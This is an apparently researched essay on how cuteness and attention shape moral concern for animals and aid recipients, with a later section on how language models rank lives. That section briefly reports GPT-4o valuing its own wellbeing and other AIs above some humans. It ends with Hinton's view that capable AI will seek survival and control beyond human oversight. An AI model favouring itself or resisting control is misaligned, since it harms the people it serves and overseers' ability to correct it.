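| Caridean shrimps | 2 | Below the threshold |
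| Penaeid shrimps | 1 | Below the threshold |
| Nautiluses | 1 | Below the threshold |

These counts measure the strength of the evidence, not how much the animals feel. Birch and colleagues weren't confident that any group failed any criterion, and groups fell short only for lack of evidence that they passed. Scientists have studied octopuses and true crabs far more than nautiluses and penaeid shrimps, so an octopus doesn't necessarily suffer more than a shrimp. A later update, *Sentience in cephalopod molluscs*, reports that squid meet five criteria and nautiluses still only one, although a manuscript version by Schnell et al. leaves squid at four.

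A law that protected only the animals with the strongest evidence of sentience would therefore repeat the biases of research. Birch and colleagues instead recommended protecting all cephalopods and decapods. They argued that existing law already protects all vertebrates by generalising from well-studied laboratory species such as rats. But their review covered only two groups, which already seemed likely to be sentient, so it can't show which other invertebrates should be protected.

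### What British law requires

The Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 followed the review's recommendation. It defines an animal as any vertebrate other than a human, any cephalopod and any decapod, according to Defra's *Animal welfare strategy for England* (2025). The Act created a committee that reports on whether ministers have properly considered how their policies affect animals' welfare, and ministers must respond to its reports in Parliament. Ministers don't have to choose the policy that is best for animals, and the Act places no duties on fishing crews or restaurants.

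The Animal Welfare Act 2006 is stronger, because it makes causing unnecessary suffering to a protected animal an offence. Birch and colleagues recommended adding cephalopods and decapods to it, but Crustacean Compassion is still asking the government to do so in its 2026 campaign, *Join the #PodSquad*. The 1986 law on animal experiments still does not cover decapods either, according to PETA UK's *Tell the Government to Close the Loophole*.

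Most of the recent argument has been about boiling crabs and lobsters alive. Separate rules on slaughter forbid causing an animal "avoidable" pain, distress or suffering. In December 2025 the government promised guidance on which methods comply, including a statement that live boiling is not acceptable. The Staff Canteen's *UK government maintains plan to end boiling of live crustaceans* explains that the guidance was not a new law. The following month the shellfish industry's trade body, SAGB (2026), complained that businesses still had no specific guidance on what the existing rules meant in practice.

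Campaigners argue that boiling decapods alive is already illegal. UK Human Rights Blog's *Decapod Crustaceans under the Law* (2026) explains their argument that boiling can take several minutes to kill an animal, while a competent person can split its body within 10 seconds, and that the extra suffering is avoidable if a less painful method exists. Neve reports in *Welsh Government considers legislation to prevent lobsters being boiled alive* that the Welsh Government has called the practice unacceptable. An expert committee will now advise it on decapod welfare throughout the UK supply chain.

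Octopuses are harder to help than crabs, although the evidence for their sentience is stronger. Birch and colleagues found no slaughter method for cephalopods that was both humane and commercially viable on a large scale, but they considered double spiking (destroying both nerve centres with a spike) a reasonable method for crabs. They concluded that octopus farming could never meet high welfare standards, because octopuses are solitary and often attack each other in confined spaces.

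The British case shows that evidence of sentience can lead to legal recognition for animals that few people find cute. So far, this recognition has had more effect on which animals ministers must consider than on what people may do to them.

### Cuteness or perceived mind?

An animal's appeal and people's beliefs about its mind could both affect how much they care about it. Mather (2019), in *Ethics and Care*, reviews work suggesting that people base moral consideration partly on intelligence, awareness and signs of pain. But an expressive face could make an animal more appealing and also make its feelings easier to imagine, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

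Mather describes a survey in which Kellert asked people to rank 33 invertebrate species by importance and explain their attitudes. They mostly expressed fear and disgust, with some positive feelings for attractive species such as butterflies. Only 27 per cent knew that an octopus is not a fish. The survey fits the idea that appearance matters, but it also shows that many people know too little about invertebrates to judge what they might feel.

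Perceived suffering does seem to matter when someone points it out. Restaurant Online's *Live boiling of crustaceans ruled incompatible with welfare law* (2025) reports a YouGov poll in which almost 80 per cent of the British public considered it unacceptable to boil crabs and lobsters alive if they feel pain. But respondents had to assume that the animals feel pain, and they could object to the practice without giving anything up. As with surveys about threatened species, the result may exaggerate how much people would consider the issue in a restaurant.

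Neither survey compared cuteness with perceived mind, so they don't show which predicts moral concern better. A direct test would vary the two separately, by pairing the same picture of an animal with different accounts of its mental abilities, and different pictures with the same account. Researchers would then need to measure choices that involve some sacrifice, such as donations or what people eat.

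Even among well-known captive animals, appeal may affect which ones get help. Mather credits the film *Free Willy* with a drastic fall in the number of orcas in aquariums, but notes no similar change for captive sea turtles. Animal welfare research is also biased. In her informal count of recent papers in the *Journal of Applied Animal Welfare Science*, 93 per cent were about mammals and none were about invertebrates.

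### Individuals or populations

**Compassionate conservation** tries to bring the welfare of individual animals into decisions about species. Its principles include "first do no harm" and "individuals matter". Supporters object to killing animals for conservation and argue that non-lethal methods can achieve the same goals. Many other conservationists judge success by whether populations and ecosystems survive, and accept killing some animals if it saves a species.

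Much of the dispute is about whether non-lethal methods work. On Kangaroo Island in Australia, where there were too many koalas, managers tried fertility control and relocation. Fertility control was too expensive and difficult to organise, and many of the relocated koalas died. Fertility control might still work with wild horses, but these failures make it risky to assume that a kinder method is always available.

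The two sides also disagree about responsibility. Conservationists who kill a fox to save numbats cause its death directly, while those who spare it allow it to kill numbats. Critics say that a strict rule against harm can lead to doing nothing, and that empathy is biased, so a policy based on compassion could favour koalas over less appealing animals that suffer just as much.

Minimising suffering differs from following a rule against harm, because it could justify killing the fox if that prevented enough painful deaths.

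An invented example shows how far apart the priorities of preventing suffering and preventing extinction can be. One project would breed a frog species with 300 animals left, and would raise its chance of survival by 40 percentage points. Another would pay for equipment to stun a million crabs before slaughter, sparing each one three minutes of pain if crabs can feel it. If the probability that they can is 50 per cent, the expected benefit is:

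1,000,000 × 3 minutes × 0.5 = 1.5 million minutes, or 25,000 hours

The frog project prevents an expected 0.4 extinctions and may not reduce suffering, while the crab project prevents no extinctions. Better data could change either estimate, but comparing the projects requires judging how many hours of pain matter as much as losing a species.

A ranking based on suffering wouldn't put wild horses near the top either. Defra reports that UK farmers raise and slaughter around 1.1 billion meat chickens a year, roughly 13,000 for every wild horse and burro on BLM land. Even if each chicken suffered far less than a horse, their numbers would give them a strong claim on the money.

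## Appeal and attention in aid to people

Donors to human causes have favourites too, though most people think that need should decide who gets help. *Why cute trumps needy when it comes to charitable giving* (2017), a World Economic Forum article by a researcher who studies what her team calls the "charity beauty premium", compares these donors with people who give to save pandas. Its first example is that American universities attract far more donations than charities that address the most pressing needs in developing countries. This is weak evidence, since graduates have reasons to support a university that are unrelated to its appeal. Small loans and disaster relief are better tests, because researchers could compare many strangers who needed help and see which of them got it.

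### Loans on Kiva

On the website Kiva, people, mostly in rich countries, make small interest-free loans to people in poorer ones. *Beauty, weight, and skin color in charitable giving* (Jenq, Pan and Theseira, 2015) analysed 6,977 loans that Kiva posted in June 2009. The average request was about $720, and each listing had a photograph, a short biography and the purpose of the loan. Lenders eventually funded every loan in the sample, so the researchers measured how long each one took to fund.

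The researchers hired 41 students in Singapore and Chicago to rate the photographs without seeing the loan details. Four students, a man and a woman from each city, rated each picture. They scored attractiveness and weight from 1 to 7 and compared skin colour with a standard chart. They also judged how needy, honest and creditworthy each borrower looked. The researchers corrected for harsh and lenient raters, then averaged the scores. The students agreed closely about weight and skin colour but less about attractiveness.

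The statistical model compared borrowers from the same country who had the same kind of business and the same local lending institution, and accounted for the size and length of the loan.

| Difference between two otherwise similar borrowers | Time to full funding |
|---|---|
| More attractive | 11% shorter |
| Heavier | 12% longer |
| Darker skin (weaker evidence) | 8% longer |
| Looks more trustworthy | 12% shorter |
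| Looks needier | 6% shorter |
| Children in the photograph | 12% longer |
| A woman instead of a man | More than 50% shorter |

The first five rows compare borrowers one standard deviation apart. The average loan took about four days to fund, and 11 per cent of that is about 10 hours. Asking for $60 less would have had the same effect as being one standard deviation more attractive.

Attractiveness therefore mattered almost twice as much as apparent need. But a photograph is a poor guide to need, and lenders could also read each borrower's biography. Looking needier helped men a lot and made almost no difference for women.

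The result for children is surprising if people respond to baby schema. But it isn't a direct test, because the borrower was still an adult and lenders may have seen the children as an extra expense.

Jenq and colleagues found little sign that lenders had a practical reason to prefer attractive borrowers. Only 1.8 per cent of the loans ended in default, and the borrower's looks didn't predict which ones. Looks mattered about as much in construction, manufacturing and transport as in services, and least in retail. If lenders expected attractive people to sell more, looks should have mattered most in retail and services.

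Attractive borrowers also tended to get their money from less experienced lenders. The researchers suggest that the bias is unconscious and weakens with practice. Alternatively, people who choose by looks may lose interest in Kiva sooner. Borrowers who looked needy also attracted newer members, so experienced lenders didn't simply switch from choosing by beauty to choosing by need.

Attractiveness helped men and women about equally on Kiva, but *Beauty, Gender, and Online Charitable Giving* (Park, Kim and Hong, 2019) found a different pattern on a crowdfunding site for donations. There, attractiveness affected gifts to women but not to men, and whether it raised or lowered those gifts depended on the donor's gender.

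The bias probably did little direct harm to these borrowers, because the local institutions had usually paid out the loans before Kiva listed them. The indirect harm could be greater, because the institutions depend on subsidised money and so have a reason to choose clients whom lenders will like. The study covers only people who had already been chosen, so it can't show how many others the institutions turned away because they were less likely to appeal to lenders.

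### Disaster relief and the evening news

Governments also choose whom to help. Eisensee and Strömberg (2007), in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, studied 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries from 1968 to 2002. The US Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance sent relief to 19 per cent of them, and the evening news on the main American networks covered about 10 per cent.

The worst disasters attract both journalists and aid, and officials may alert the press to disasters they already plan to help with. Comparing relief for disasters that were and weren't on the news would therefore be misleading. The researchers needed something that changed a disaster's coverage but was unrelated to how much help its victims needed.

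They used two measures of competing news. The first was whether the disaster happened around the time of the Olympic Games. The second, which they call news pressure, was the number of minutes that broadcasts spent on their top three items, averaged over the 40 days after the disaster. The Olympics don't change how deadly a flood in Bangladesh is, so if victims are less likely to get relief around the time of the Games, the likely reason is that the Games pushed the flood off the news.

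Two storms in India show how this could happen. One killed 250 people at a quiet time for news. The networks covered it, and two days later the American ambassador declared it a disaster, which released relief money. The other killed 278 people about a year later, on the day of a school shooting near Atlanta. The networks didn't cover that storm, and its victims received no US government relief.

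Across all the disasters, each extra minute of news pressure lowered the chance of coverage by 1.63 percentage points and the chance of relief by 1.19. If competing news affects relief only by displacing coverage, then:

effect of coverage on relief = change in relief ÷ change in coverage = 1.19 ÷ 1.63 = 0.73

By this calculation, coverage raised the chance of relief by 73 percentage points for disasters that were on the news only when little else was happening. The same calculation with the Olympics gives 114 points, which is impossible for a probability and shows how imprecise these estimates are. The researchers' combined estimate, which accounts for the numbers of people killed and affected, is 68 points, with a margin of error of about 50 points.

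The effect on a typical disaster is much smaller, because a catastrophe like the 2004 Indian Ocean earthquake will get relief regardless of other news, and many minor disasters will get none either way. Eisensee and Strömberg conclude that coverage is unlikely to raise the chance of relief by more than 16 percentage points on average. Still, a disaster during the Olympics needed three times as many deaths to have the same chance of relief as one at an ordinary time.

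The main threat to this conclusion is that big news stories might distract officials directly. To test this, the researchers left out the one-third of disasters with the highest news pressure each year. The estimated effect of coverage hardly changed, though it became less precise. The link between the Olympics and relief also remained when they left out four politically charged Games. Neither the Olympics nor news pressure was related to how many people a disaster killed or affected. These results are much stronger evidence of cause and effect than the link between web searches and conservation grants.

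The study measures the effect of attention but doesn't show why coverage mattered. Viewers may have felt sympathy and put pressure on politicians, or politicians may have wanted good publicity. Attention can change what a government does even if its officials feel nothing for the victims.

The networks also covered disasters very unevenly, reporting on about 30 per cent of earthquakes and volcanic disasters but less than 5 per cent of epidemics, droughts and food shortages. The researchers calculate that a food shortage would have to kill almost 39,000 times as many people as a volcano to have the same chance of coverage. In their model, though, ten times as many deaths raise the chance of coverage by only about 10 percentage points, so a gap of 40 or 50 points between two kinds of disaster becomes a ratio in the tens of thousands. The ratio reflects how little the number of deaths affected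 coverage and doesn't measure the value of a life. By a similar calculation, a disaster in Africa would have to kill 45 times as many people as one in Europe to have the same chance of coverage.

News coverage is still skewed towards some kinds of disaster. Fetzer and Garg (2025) examined how 466 news sources in 123 countries have covered disasters abroad since 2016. Earthquakes, accidents and wildfires got more attention than floods, droughts and extreme temperatures, although coverage was also strongly related to the number of deaths. They measured only coverage, so their results don't show whether aid still follows it.

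### One child or millions

The best-known explanation for uneven giving is the identifiable victim effect, the idea that people give more to help a particular person than to help many people described by statistics. In 1987, for example, the American public sent more than $700,000 to a child who had fallen into a well in Texas.

Small, Loewenstein and Slovic tested the effect with real money in *Sympathy and callousness* (2007). They paid people around a Pennsylvania university $5 to fill in an unrelated survey, then gave them a letter asking for a donation to Save the Children. Some letters had a picture and description of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who faced severe hunger. Others described food shortages affecting millions of people in several African countries.

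In the first experiment, which had 121 participants, people gave an average of $2.83 for Rokia and $1.17 in response to the statistics. When the researchers told some participants about the identifiable victim effect before they gave, the gap nearly closed, but only because gifts for Rokia fell to $1.36. Gifts in response to the statistics hardly changed, at $1.26. In another experiment, adding the statistics to Rokia's story cut the average gift from $2.38 to $1.43.

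Only Rokia's letter had a photograph, a single recipient and a promise that the money would go to her, so even a reliable difference in donations wouldn't show which of these mattered.

The difference has not proved reliable. In a large replication, *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024) found no support for the effect. In the first experiment by Small and colleagues, the kind of victim explained about 6 per cent of the variation in donations not explained by other factors. In the replication it explained none, with an upper limit of 0.3 per cent. *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the identified victim effect*, with 2,003 participants, also failed to reproduce the result of a related 2005 experiment, in which a single child with a name and a face attracted more money than a group.

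Some evidence for a weaker version remains. Small and colleagues describe an earlier field experiment in which people gave more to build a house for a needy family if the charity had already chosen the family, even though they knew nothing else about it. In *The more empathic, the fairer*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) asked people to divide limited resources between two recipients, and people gave priority to recipients with a name and a photograph. A face may matter more in a direct choice between two people than in a single appeal. But neither result has been tested as well as those of the failed replications, and it would be a mistake to assume that one sad story reliably raises more money than a statistic.

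The Kiva result doesn't depend on this effect, because every borrower's profile had a photo and a story, and lenders still favored some borrowers over others based on their appearance.

Small and colleagues also offer a defence of identifiable victims similar to the one for flagship species. A child on a poster may attract money that nobody would otherwise give, even if that money would do more good elsewhere. This defence, too, fails if the child raises no more than statistics do.

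### Rules based on need

Unlike animals, people have protections against other people's preferences. Animals can't vote, sue or complain to a newspaper. Many countries give their citizens equal legal status and rights regardless of how they look, and people refused by a hospital or benefits office can often appeal. Institutions therefore need criteria they can defend to the people they turn down.

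In the United States, the order in which patients are offered a liver from a dead donor depends heavily on a score, based mainly on blood tests, that estimates their risk of dying soon without a transplant. Practical matters such as blood type and distance also count, but a patient's face, charm, life story and the number of people who would miss them don't. Sentiment can still play a part elsewhere, for instance when doctors decide whom to put on the waiting list or when a family appeals to the public for a living donor.

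The Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance had a much looser rule. According to Eisensee and Strömberg, a disaster had to be too big for the affected community to cope with, the community's representatives had to want help, and helping had to be in the interest of the US government. These criteria don't include television coverage, but they also provide no way to measure need, and the last one leaves a lot of room for politics.

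Even so, relief matched need more closely than news coverage did. The chance of relief rose about as much with the number of people affected as with the number killed, while news coverage depended far more on deaths. Droughts received relief more often than earthquakes (30 per cent against 21 per cent), although the networks covered far fewer of them. The average drought was much larger, which was a need-based reason to provide relief more often. A loose rule seems to have kept news coverage from deciding the clear cases, but not the borderline ones.

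Private donors have no such rule. Jenq and colleagues cite research finding that official aid has gone increasingly to poorer and more democratic countries since the Cold War ended, while lending on Kiva appears to favour relatively rich and less democratic ones.

Kiva's borrowers and the victims of foreign disasters also can't vote in the countries that help them, so both cases come from an area where people are least protected. Eisensee and Strömberg suggest that the media may influence foreign policy more than domestic policy, because voters have more direct knowledge of what happens at home.

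But votes can also introduce bias. In *Bureaucracy and Political Bias*, Farkas and Kim (2025) studied how officials at the US Federal Emergency Management Agency responded to floods. Officials were 4 percentage points less likely to flag a county when its political alignment with the president was one standard deviation lower. Flood victims who can vote are harder for a government to ignore than flood victims abroad, but their protection may depend partly on how their neighbours voted.

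## How language models rank animals and people

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from human writing, so they may pick up human favourites. Researchers have mostly tested for this by asking models to choose between people, animals or statements. In a few newer tests, they give the model a task and watch what it does.

### From choices to exchange rates

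Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak and a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. The models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers usually asked each question ten times and swapped the order of the options, because some models favour one letter regardless of which outcome it represents.

They then placed the outcomes on a single scale of utility, meaning how much the model appears to value each one. A model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, so the method gives each outcome a bell curve of possible utilities instead of a fixed number:

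probability of choosing x over y = Φ((mean of x − mean of y) ÷ √(variance of x + variance of y))

Φ converts a distance on the standard bell curve into a probability. If the two means are equal, the probability is 50 per cent, and it rises as x's mean increases relative to y's.

To compare lives, the researchers varied the number of people in each group and fitted a curve:

utility of N lives = a × ln(N) + b

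The logarithm means that every doubling of N adds the same amount of utility. An **exchange rate** is the number of lives in one group that has the same utility as one life in another.

Suppose a model chooses to save 10 people from Northland over 10 people from Southland in 16 of 20 answers, or 80 per cent. If the two variances add up to 1, the means must be 0.84 apart. If a is 0.5 for both countries, the utilities are equal when:

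0.5 × ln(Southlanders) = 0.5 × ln(Northlanders) + 0.84

Southlanders ÷ Northlanders = e^(0.84 ÷ 0.5) ≈ 5.4

The model would therefore exchange about 5.4 Southlanders for one Northlander. If its choices depended less on the numbers, with a at only 0.25, the same 80 per cent preference would give a rate of about 29. A high exchange rate can mean that the model strongly prefers one group, or that it barely responds to how many people are saved. The huge ratio between food shortages and volcanoes in American news coverage had a similar cause.

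### Nationality, religion and other AIs

The best-known exchange rates come from GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that it would trade roughly 10 American lives for one Japanese life, and 10 Christian lives for one atheist life. It also ranked lives in Pakistan above those in China, and both well above those in the United States. Japan is rich and still ranked far above the United States, so concern for poorer countries could explain only part of the order.

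The researchers also found that GPT-4o ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some humans. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports a related bias, in which models favoured job candidates and technologies connected with themselves, even when told to be neutral.

Informal reruns of the exchange-rate method on newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1, again produced unequal rates between groups of people. Only Grok 4 Fast's rates were roughly equal across race and sex. These reruns have the same weaknesses as the original.

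### Farmed animals, pets and chimpanzees

*Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) tested models for speciesism, or discrimination based on species. The researchers gave 17 models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, DeepSeek and xAI 1,003 statements, such as one praising the softness of a pigskin jacket. On average, the models classified 86 per cent of the statements as speciesist but only 34 per cent as morally wrong. Newer and more capable models were not consistently more critical.

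The models condemned fur most often (49 per cent of statements), followed by hunting (38), leather (30) and meat (28). They condemned 69 per cent of the statements about rabbits, compared with 27 per cent of those about sheep. Rabbits are arguably cuter, but the statements about the two animals may also describe different uses, which could explain some of the difference.

The statements left out cats and dogs, which the researchers tested separately. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a Claude Sonnet model to continue phrases about killing, processing or eating an animal. The models continued neutrally or approvingly 59 per cent of the time when the animal was a pig, cow or chicken, but refused 95 per cent of the time when it was a cat, dog or dolphin. Gemini was the main exception and objected to most of the prompts about farmed animals too.

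This is the clearest evidence that language models treat pets differently from farmed animals, but it doesn't show that they are fonder of pets. In most English-language writing, recipes for pork are common and recipes for dog are taboo, so a model could produce the same answers by following convention.

The researchers also gave seven models dilemmas that psychologists had used with people. In one set, the respondent could rescue only one of two sinking boats. In another, a human and a chimpanzee, or two members of the same species, needed the same medicine. The medicine dilemmas specified each patient's cognitive ability and held the capacity to suffer constant.

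| Choice | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| One human or up to 100 dogs or pigs | Nearly always saved the human | Favoured humans less strongly, especially children |
| Human or equally capable chimpanzee | No preference | Favoured the human |
| Human or more capable chimpanzee | Five of seven favoured the chimpanzee, two had no preference | Favoured the human |
| Human or less capable chimpanzee | Six of seven favoured the human | Favoured the human, but less decisively |
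| Two members of one species, one more capable | Nearly all favoured the more capable one | Weak preference for the more capable one |

Most models therefore ranked by mental capacity when the question stated it. In the boat dilemmas, they may have assumed that humans have greater mental capacity than dogs or pigs, which would explain why they saved one person over 100 animals. Jotautaitė and colleagues consider this interpretation tentative. Stating mental capacity draws attention to it, and a model might give equal weight to an irrelevant trait if the question emphasised that instead. The models had also probably seen the original questionnaires in their training data.

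An earlier study, *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (2023), also found that most models put humans before pets, although Llama 2 was closer to neutral.

Ranking by mental capacity differs from the sentience-based approach in British law. It could also have uncomfortable results when applied to people, because the models prioritized the more capable of two humans more strongly than people did.

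None of these tests varied how cute an animal was. Jotautaitė and colleagues list cuteness among the attributes that future experiments should vary independently.

### Paying to avoid an animal

A model can condemn cruelty in writing without giving anything up. *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models control of tractors in a simulated corn harvest, where animals sometimes blocked the route. The model could drive over the animal without using extra fuel, swerve around it or take a much longer detour. Swerving usually took 2 units of fuel from a supply of about 200, and each tractor had enough to finish the harvest without hitting anything.

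In the main version, the instructions said that the crew's score would depend partly on its morality, without defining the word or mentioning animals. GPT-5.6 Terra drove over 0.4 per cent of the animals, and GPT-4o mini drove over 98.8 per cent. All nine models avoided nearly all the rocks, which would have damaged the tractor, so they could use the controls. Terra also brought in the best harvest, which suggests that sparing the animals did little to reduce it.

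The other models were GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Small 3.2. All nine drove over wild animals, such as boars and opossums, more often than farm animals, such as pigs and chickens. Brazilek and colleagues suggest that the models were protecting the farmer's property more than showing compassion. Sol's messages partly support this, since Sol also avoided hay bales and said it didn't want to damage them.

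The two studies compared different animals, which may explain why this result seems to reverse the earlier one, in which models accepted harm to farmed animals but refused to discuss harming others. Cats, dogs and dolphins are popular, while opossums and boars are not, and neither study compared a popular wild animal with an unpopular one. Ownership is also easier to notice in a game about a family farm. The field included both geese and wild geese, and comparing the two would help separate the effect of ownership from that of appearance.

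The instructions mattered far more than the kind of animal. Each of the six models tested without the line about morality drove over at least 84 per cent of the animals. Even with that line, adding four points about how the tractor worked raised Claude Sonnet 5's rate from 3 to 18 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 4 to 39 per cent. Adding other text of the same length made no difference.

### What models know about threatened species

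A model that advised conservation funders could favour well-known species without any preference for them, because it knew more about them. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for IUCN Red List Species Information*, Uryu (2025) tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3 on 21,955 species. The models placed species in the correct biological groups about 95 per cent of the time, but gave the right Red List category 27 per cent of the time. GPT-4.1 gave the right category most often, at 43 per cent. The average error was about one category, such as calling an endangered species vulnerable.

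Across the tasks, accuracy was 6.5 per cent higher for vertebrates than for invertebrates. Uryu describes this as a bias towards charismatic vertebrates, but comparing two such broad groups can't show whether the gap comes from charisma or from the amount of available information. Most vertebrates aren't especially charismatic, and the vertebrates in the sample included 5,055 fish and only 193 mammals. Scientists' uneven attention to species would be enough to produce a gap like this.

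No published study appears to have tested whether language models recommend more money for popular species. A researcher could test this by giving a model the same cost, extinction risk and chance of success for two species, then swapping their names. If the model recommended more money whenever "tiger" replaced the name of a snail, it would be favouring tigers for reasons unrelated to the project.

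### Attractive faces

Multimodal models, which process images as well as text, allow a more direct test of appearance. *Beauty and the Bias* (2025) compared how these models judged people in original photographs and in versions edited to make their faces more attractive. The scenarios covered jobs, personal traits and conditions associated with stereotypes. On average, attractiveness made a statistically significant difference in 83.8 per cent of the scenarios. The figure was 90.1 per cent for DeepSeek, 89.0 per cent for Gemma and 79.1 per cent, the lowest, for Phi-3.5.

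These percentages are the share of scenarios in which the overall pattern of answers changed, not the share of people who got a better or worse answer, so a small but consistent shift could count as a bias. Still, the comparison used edited versions of the same faces, so it is better evidence about appearance than the Kiva loan data, where attractive borrowers may have differed in other ways.

*Beauty is in the AI of the beholder* (2026) reports that multimodal models systematically overrate facial attractiveness. This is a different problem from favoring attractive people, because a model could score everyone too high without treating attractive people any better.

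The attractiveness studies don't show whether models respond to baby schema. To test this, researchers could show a multimodal model altered portraits like those Glocker and colleagues used and ask it to divide medicine or money between the two versions of each face. Asking only which face is cuter would show that the model recognises cuteness, but not whether cuteness affects its decisions.

### Do the answers reveal preferences?

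Exchange rates depend on wording that shouldn't matter. In the reruns on newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5 valued "undocumented immigrants" more than any other category of immigrant but put "illegal aliens" near the bottom, although both terms describe the same people. The model may have been responding to the phrase's tone rather than to the group.

The original question was also ambiguous. It described the two options as observations and asked which "implied state of the world" the model would prefer. News that 1,000 people had been saved from a disease could imply that many others were ill. When a critic reworded the question, GPT-4o's preferences between nationalities and religions became much weaker. Mazeika wrote in an online discussion that letting models reason before they answer brings the exchange rates much closer to 1.

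Models also give unstable answers to questions that aren't about lives. *Right vs. Right* (2024) found that leading models of the time gave consistent answers only 60 to 80 per cent of the time across four wordings of the same moral dilemma. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell changed superficial features of an opinion survey, such as the order of the answers. This often shifted the responses of five models by more than the typical difference between human respondents from different countries.

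Mazeika and colleagues checked whether the models' utilities changed when they translated the questions into seven languages, introduced typing errors, relabelled the options or inserted long passages of computer code before the question. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini remained highly correlated throughout. This is good evidence that the models' broad rankings are stable, but the ranking of countries could change while the overall correlation stayed high, because the options also include outcomes as far apart as an asteroid strike and a free kayak, which a model can rank consistently even if its order of France and Japan varies.

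Forced choices are also a problem because a model may have no preference. Khan and colleagues gave GPT-4o pairs of countries and asked whose lives it valued more. It favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no middle option, but chose "no preference" for every pair on a five-point scale. *Mind the Gap* (2026) tested 24 models on other value questions and found that, when they could answer "equal preference" or "depends", they did so between 48 and 100 per cent of the time.

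Mazeika and colleagues' method leaves some room for neutrality. They argue that a model which always answers "A" is expressing indifference, and that averaging over both orders of the options turns this into a 50–50 split. A neutral answer may also hide a bias. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) added a "skip" option to tests of social bias and found that it rarely changed the results by more than five percentage points. Models that skipped often weren't reliably less biased when they did answer.

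The forced choices may therefore measure a tiebreaker. GPT-4o could value all lives equally and still lean slightly towards one country when it has to pick, and the logarithmic curve could turn that lean into a rate of 10 to 1. A tiebreaker would matter if a system had one dose of medicine and two equally sick patients. It would matter much less if one patient needed the medicine more and the system gave need more weight than nationality.

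Even a stable answer may not predict what a model does. In *Utility Engineering*, the largest models chose their highest-utility option in more than 60 per cent of open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. This suggests that the utilities also predict less restricted answers, but the models were only writing text. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026) makes the same criticism of earlier animal-welfare benchmarks, which don't test whether a model that expresses concern for animals acts on it when it can use tools.

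Results also differ between action tests. According to Brazilek and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best of four models at avoiding harm to animals when booking travel, but worst of the same four in the tractor game. In the travel test, a model has to notice a harm that nobody has mentioned. In the tractor game, the model is told about the animal and has to decide whether to give something up to spare it. A model could be good at one and bad at the other, as people can.

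A language model can also rank animals and people without affection, just as a hospital's computer can put patients in order without caring about any of them. The model may only be repeating a common opinion, such as one about dogs. Learned affection, meaning an acquired disposition to care that responds to a being's features, would have to influence choices across many situations, including ones where caring means giving something up. The tractor game tests part of this, and its results suggest that these models' willingness to spare animals depends heavily on what their instructions emphasise.

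### How training could produce these preferences

The first possible source is **uneven text**. A language model begins its training by learning to predict what comes next in a huge collection of writing. If people usually describe dogs as companions and pigs as food, a model that predicts their writing well will learn the difference without needing a rule that dogs matter more.

Two findings fit this explanation. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of larger models resemble one another, even when different companies made them, and suggested overlapping training text as a cause. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* gave GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans pairs of life stories that differed in features such as income and longevity. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. Human valuations have clearly entered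 the model, but neither result separates the effect of text from that of later training. It is also hard to explain the large preference for Japanese over American lives as simply copied from English-language writing.

How a text is written may matter as well as its subject. *Assert, don't describe* (2026) studied which linguistic features shift models' reasoning about animal welfare. It compared, for example, a sentence calling the rescue of trapped animals a "moral duty" with one calling it a "protocol". Its test questions offered two answers with similar vocabulary but different conclusions, so a model couldn't do well just by being familiar with the language of animal welfare.

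**Human ratings** are another possible source. After the first stage of training, developers often have people compare a model's answers, then train it to produce the kind people prefer. If raters liked sympathetic answers about pets but found the same sympathy for chickens preachy, the model could learn to treat the animals differently. Jotautaitė and colleagues suspect that both training text and this kind of training contribute to speciesism in models, but they call this speculation. To test the effect of ratings, researchers would need to compare the same model before and after it was trained on them.

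**Deliberate training** has the most direct evidence, because Mazeika and colleagues changed a model's preferences themselves. They used a larger model to simulate panels of six American citizens voting on each question, then trained a version of Llama 3.1 to match the votes. If four of the six chose option A, the training pushed the model towards choosing A two-thirds of the time.

Before this training, the model agreed with the panel's majority on 73.2 per cent of the test questions. Afterwards it agreed on 90.6 per cent, including questions it hadn't seen in training. The experiment shows that developers can change a model's stated preferences on purpose, but not that OpenAI intended GPT-4o to value some nationalities more than others. The simulated citizens may also have inherited biases from the model that played them.

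## What affection from an AI would protect

Developers can change which outcomes a model claims to prefer, and some researchers hope developers will eventually build AI systems that care about people. The best-known proposal comes from Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for his work on neural networks. He expects AI to become much more intelligent than people. He told CNN in August 2026 that people couldn't keep control of such systems just by outthinking them (Egan, 2026, *Godfather of AI*).

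### Hinton's AI mothers

Hinton suggested at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025 that AI systems should have "maternal instincts". He argued that any capable AI will try to stay alive and gain more control (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). The only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother.

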